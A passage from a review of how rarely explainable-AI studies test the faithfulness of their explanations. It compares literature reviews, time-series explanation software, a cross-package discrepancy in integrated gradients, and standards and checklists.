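Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They kept 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 of these introduced a new one. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. User studies appeared in 22 percent of the 312 papers, and about a quarter of those, or roughly 5 percent of the 312, involved experts in the field.

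A paper counts toward the 58 percent with a quantitative test if it uses any numerical measure of an explanation's quality, even its length. The table shows, for some of these measures, how many of the 361 papers Nauta and colleagues list under each. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Measure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement with expert knowledge or human annotations | 62 |
| Size of the explanation | 39 |
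| Deleting or adding inputs step by step, in order of importance | 31 |
| Synthetic data with a known answer | 18 |
| Deleting single inputs and comparing the effect with their importance | 10 |
| Deleting all the important inputs at once | 6 |
| Randomising the network's weights | 5 |

The most common measure in the table was agreement with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility. Only 45 papers, or 12 percent, ran any of the three deletion tests. Another common measure was how well an explanation reproduces the network's predictions. A short list of rules that matches 95 percent of the predictions would score well on this measure, even if the network reaches them in a different way.

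Testing seems to have become more common. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada in which only 5 percent of papers evaluated their method and quantified the result. Another review, by Nunes and Jannach, found some evaluation beyond toy examples in 21 percent of 190 studies published between 1990 and 2017. The choice of conferences may explain part of the difference between these figures and those of Nauta and colleagues. But within their sample, the share of papers with quantitative tests also rose slightly from 2016 to 2020, while the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. The share with user studies stayed at about 20 percent.

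### Papers that apply an existing method

Saarela and Podgorelec reviewed journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024, in fields from cancer diagnosis to manufacturing. They left out papers that introduced a method without applying it to a specific problem. Of the articles they reviewed, 58 percent did not evaluate their explanations, 20 percent gave anecdotal evidence, 8 percent asked experts and 19 percent used a quantitative metric. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some articles used several kinds of evaluation.

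Every article in this sample had met at least seven of ten general criteria for research quality, so these criteria don't ensure that authors check their explanations. The sample may even overstate how often authors do so, because it includes only articles with "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Authors who add a SHAP plot without using either term may be less familiar with the tests.

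Saarela and Podgorelec misread the earlier review by Nauta and colleagues when they describe their own figures as in line with it. They cite it as finding that only one in three papers evaluates its explanations with anecdotal evidence, but it found that one in three uses only anecdotal evidence. They also write in their abstract that most studies rely on anecdotal evidence or expert opinion, which is misleading because, by their own count, at most 28 percent do and most have no evaluation.

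Reviews of work on machines and sensors found even fewer tests. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 journal articles from 2015 to 2021 on detecting, diagnosing and predicting machine failures. Its results table lists a metric for explanation quality in only one article, a study of damage to a steel beam that scored its LIME explanations for stability and fit. The other 34 include the engine study by Hong and colleagues, which compared a SHAP ranking with a regression tree, because the review did not count that comparison as a metric.

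One in 35 is not the testing rate for attribution methods, because many of the articles used rules or simple models that people can read directly. Nor and colleagues list only four articles, including the steel-beam study, under LRP or methods that work with any model, such as SHAP and LIME. Four articles are too few to give a reliable rate. The review also relied on one person for all the searching, selecting and coding. Its published version, *Overview of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic and Health Management* (Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2021), calls the use of such metrics "nearly nonexistent" and contrasts this with healthcare, where the quality of explanations is an active research topic.

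Wichrowski, Ostrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Explainable Semi-Supervised Methods in Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, reviewed 54 papers on networks and other models that learn from time series with few labels. They sorted the papers by how the authors had supported their claims about explainability:

- **No validation (16 papers):** The authors claim that the model is explainable but do not test this.
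- **Indirect validation (37 papers):** The authors show heatmaps or case studies, report better predictions, remove parts of the model to see what changes, or point out that the results agree with expert knowledge.
- **Direct validation (1 paper):** The authors measure properties such as faithfulness or stability, or ask people to judge the explanations by set criteria.

According to the abstract, nearly 70 percent of the papers report some validation. This is true only if a heatmap counts as validation. Only 2 percent report direct validation. That 2 percent is a single paper, which uses a set of readable rules to predict the energy use of buildings and tests its explanations on one dataset. None of the ten papers that explained an already trained model, including the SHAP studies, validated the explanations directly.

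*A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) reviews 50 studies that forecast electricity demand, prices or renewable generation. Of these, 62 percent explained a finished model, mostly with SHAP. The abstract lists robustness testing and the reporting of computing costs as gaps, and puts "23% of studies" after the second. The figure therefore seems to be the share that reported computing costs, though readers could easily mistake it for a testing rate. It can't be an exact share of all 50 studies, because 23 percent of 50 is 11.5.

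The energy review describes some careful tests. In one study of demand forecasts, the explanations stayed consistent across forecast horizons in over 99 percent of cases. A study of wind power compared SHAP and LIME with the measured effect of changing the inputs, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Another study gave each price forecast a trust score based on how well its SHAP values matched the model's usual behaviour. Traders can use this score to spot unusual forecasts, but forecasts would also score high if the explanations were wrong in the same way every time.

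### Why the shares cannot be averaged

The table puts the counts side by side.

| Review | Studies | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers that introduce a method | 2014–2020 | 58% quantitative test, 33% anecdotal evidence only |
| Saarela and Podgorelec | 512 journal articles that apply a method | 2021–early 2024 | 19% quantitative metric, over 58% no evaluation |
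| Nor and colleagues | 35 journal articles on machine failures | 2015–2021 | 3% metric for explanation quality |
| Wichrowski and colleagues | 54 papers on time series with few labels | Up to January 2026 | 2% direct, 69% indirect, 30% no validation |

Suppose researchers train an LSTM on accelerometer data, publish a SHAP plot and comment that it makes sense for the foot sensor to be the most important. Wichrowski and colleagues would count this as indirect validation and include the study among the 70 percent with some validation. Saarela and Podgorelec would probably count it as anecdotal evidence, or as no evaluation if the plot had appeared without comment. Nor and colleagues would record no metric. The same study could therefore count as validated in one review and untested in another.

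Pooling the papers from different reviews does not give a reliable overall testing rate, because the result depends on how many papers of each kind the reviewers included. Nauta and colleagues found quantitative tests in 58 percent of 312 papers, and Saarela and Podgorelec found them in 19 percent of 512 articles. Together, that is 278 papers, or 34 percent of the total. If Saarela and Podgorelec had included twice as many articles with the same testing rate, the pooled figure would be 28 percent. Pooling would also count some papers twice. For example, a 2019 study by Rajendran and colleagues on detecting anomalies in radio signals appears in both the review of machine failures and the review of time series with few labels.

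The difference between 58 and 19 percent suggests that authors test new methods more often than they test the explanations in applied work. This makes sense because a new method has to outperform older ones, whereas an applied paper can succeed on the accuracy of its predictions. But the reviews also cover different years and different conferences or journals, so the type of paper may not explain the whole gap.

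Differences between studies also prevent reviewers from combining test results. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) decided against a statistical summary because the studies they reviewed used different machines, datasets, faults, networks and explanation methods.

### Software for making and scoring explanations

A lack of software is no longer a good reason to skip a test. For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in December 2025 and found six packages that met their criteria. The synthetic-data package xaitimesynth was not among them. The table gives the number of explanation methods and evaluation scores in each package. Many packages reuse methods or scores from others, so adding up a column would count some of them more than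 once.

| Package | Explanation methods | Of these, made for time series | Evaluation scores | Of these, made for time series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 | – |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | – |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Several of these packages build on Captum, a general library for networks written in PyTorch, a common deep learning toolkit. Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma (2022), in *TSInterpret*, compared 21 explanation libraries and listed Captum as supporting tables, text and images, but not time series. For text, it returns attributions for single predictions. Many of its methods can also run on a sensor signal, because the program treats the signal as a grid of numbers, but they do not account for the order of the readings. tsCaptum applies five of these methods to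 time series and groups the readings into segments to save computing time, so the user has to choose a segment length, as with SHAP.

The first release of TSInterpret offered four methods, and users could produce and plot an explanation with a few lines of code. Two of the methods search for counterfactuals. One, CoMTE, replaces as few channels as possible with those of a reference recording to change the predicted class. In an example from Höllig and colleagues, a network classified an accelerometer recording as walking, and CoMTE changed the signal on one axis to get a prediction of running. Users can partly test such an explanation by running the network on the altered recording and checking that the class changes. This doesn't show that the network normally uses that axis to tell walking from running, since other changes might have had the same effect.

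Höllig and colleagues planned to add evaluation scores to TSInterpret, but by the end of 2025 it still had none. Two of them instead helped build XTSC-Bench, which combines TSInterpret's explanation methods with scores from Quantus. XTSC-Bench's code was last changed in October 2023, and unlike the other five packages, it isn't available from PyPI, the standard Python package index.

Of the six packages, Quantus has the most scores and is by far the most popular on GitHub. The packages offer 52 different scores, of which 27 alter the input or the network, 15 compare the explanation with a known answer and 10 work in other ways. Peter and colleagues classify 44 of them as compatible with time series, but warn that some scores assume the inputs matter independently of each other, which is not true of neighbouring readings. The only two scores made for time series, both in time_interpret, compare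 the explanation with a known answer, so researchers can't use them on ordinary gait or engine recordings, which have no known answer.

None of the 52 scores evaluates explanations in terms of frequency, although many sensor signals differ mainly in their rhythms. SIGN-XAI-2 can produce frequency-based explanations with DFT-LRP, which adds a Fourier transform, a description of the signal as a sum of waves, and passes the relevance from the time points to the frequencies. LRP's usual rule for linear layers works here because the transform only adds up weighted values.

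Peter and colleagues applied DFT-LRP to a network that distinguished male from female speakers using recordings of the word "nine". Relevance over time was scattered across the signal's peaks, but relevance over frequency was concentrated between 165 and 255 Hz for a woman and between 90 and 155 Hz for a man, the usual ranges of the voice's basic pitch. The frequency explanation is much easier to understand, but the researchers checked it against only two recordings and what they already knew about voices. A deletion test would be harder to design for frequencies than for time points, because removing one frequency changes the signal at every moment.

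At most 19 percent of the studies in Saarela and Podgorelec's sample could have used such evaluation software, because the rest computed no metric. Among the articles on machine failures, at most one could have. GitHub users had starred Quantus 631 times and TSInterpret 144 times, but stars indicate interest among programmers rather than use in published studies.

### One method in two programs

Shared software would make results more comparable if different programs gave the same explanation for the same method. To check whether they do, Peter and colleagues trained a CNN to detect right bundle branch block in ECGs and computed integrated gradients with two packages: TSInterpret, which uses Captum's code, and SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit's. Both used a baseline of zero and 50 steps.

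The explanations were very different. Over 443 test recordings, their rank correlation averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5. Peter and colleagues also compared the top 5 percent of readings in each explanation. They divided the number of readings that both explanations marked by the number that at least one marked, and got an average of 0.26. If each explanation marks 100 readings, about 41 are the same. Two random selections would share about five.

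The programs' results partly matched on the most important readings but not on the order of the rest. Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. One program may have kept the plus and minus signs of the attributions while the other dropped them. If the values were spread evenly around zero, this alone would give a rank correlation of about 0 and an overlap of about a third, which is close to the reported results.

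In their example, only the Zennit version marked the M-shaped wave that cardiologists associate with this condition. This doesn't prove that the Zennit version is correct, because the network may not use that wave. A better check is to add up the integrated gradients, which should equal the difference between the network's output on the real recording and its output on the baseline, apart from a small error due to the limited number of steps. If a program's values fail this check, it has not computed integrated gradients as defined.

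The other four methods that Peter and colleagues compared, including gradient saliency and occlusion, gave identical results in different packages. So did the only evaluation score that two packages had implemented separately. One mismatch among five methods does not show how common such differences are. But integrated gradients is a standard method, and readers would expect to be able to reproduce an explanation from the method's name, baseline and number of steps. Authors therefore also need to name the package they used.

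### What standards define and checklists ask for

Wichrowski and colleagues use definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but these don't settle such questions because they prescribe no test, dataset or minimum score. A 2020 ISO document separates interpretability, which is how well people understand the underlying technology, from explainability, which concerns how a system arrived at a particular result. A 2025 standard defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a specified human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour.

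The 2025 definition is useful because it requires developers to say who the explanation is for. A technician and a network's programmer may need different explanations of the same prediction. The definition also refers to the reasons for the system's behaviour, so a convincing but false explanation should not qualify. But to show that a system meets the definition, developers would still have to decide how to measure understanding and how to establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the real ones.

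Researchers in this field don't yet have an agreed test for explanations. In August 2026, Tang and colleagues still listed standardised evaluation among the main needs in machine fault diagnosis, and Peter and colleagues called for a shared, standardised effort in time-series classification.

A standard could also do harm if it confused plausibility with faithfulness. Tang and colleagues propose transparency, comprehensibility and credibility as the basic criteria for industrial explanations. By their definition, a comprehensible explanation must correspond to known physical signs of a fault, such as particular vibration frequencies. This would make explanations more useful to technicians, but if a network relied on an irrelevant resonance of one test machine, a faithful explanation would fail the criterion, while an unfaithful one that marked the expected frequencies would pass.

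Nauta and colleagues avoid this problem by listing faithfulness and plausibility separately, under the names correctness and coherence. These are two of twelve properties that they recommend researchers consider. The others include whether equal inputs get equal explanations, whether the explanation is short, and whether it meets the user's needs. For some tests, they also specify what authors should report:

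- **Deletion tests:** a comparison with a random order or another baseline.
- **Synthetic data:** evidence, such as near-perfect accuracy, that the network learned the intended rule.
- **Randomised weights:** several runs, in case one random network happens to produce a similar explanation.

Nauta and colleagues advise authors to choose several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. Authors who follow this advice may wrongly treat all twelve as equally important. A short, stable explanation that agrees with expert opinion does well on at least three properties but can still be wrong about the network.

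The list is the closest thing to a reporting checklist in these reviews. Several of the reviewers followed a formal checklist, the 27-item PRISMA, but it covers how reviewers search for and select studies, not how researchers in a single study made or tested an explanation.

Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties describe the finished explanation, so they leave out much of what another researcher would need to reproduce it. They don't require authors to report the replacement value, which can strongly affect a SHAP explanation, or the software used. Changing only the software changed the integrated gradients for every ECG that Peter and colleagues tested.
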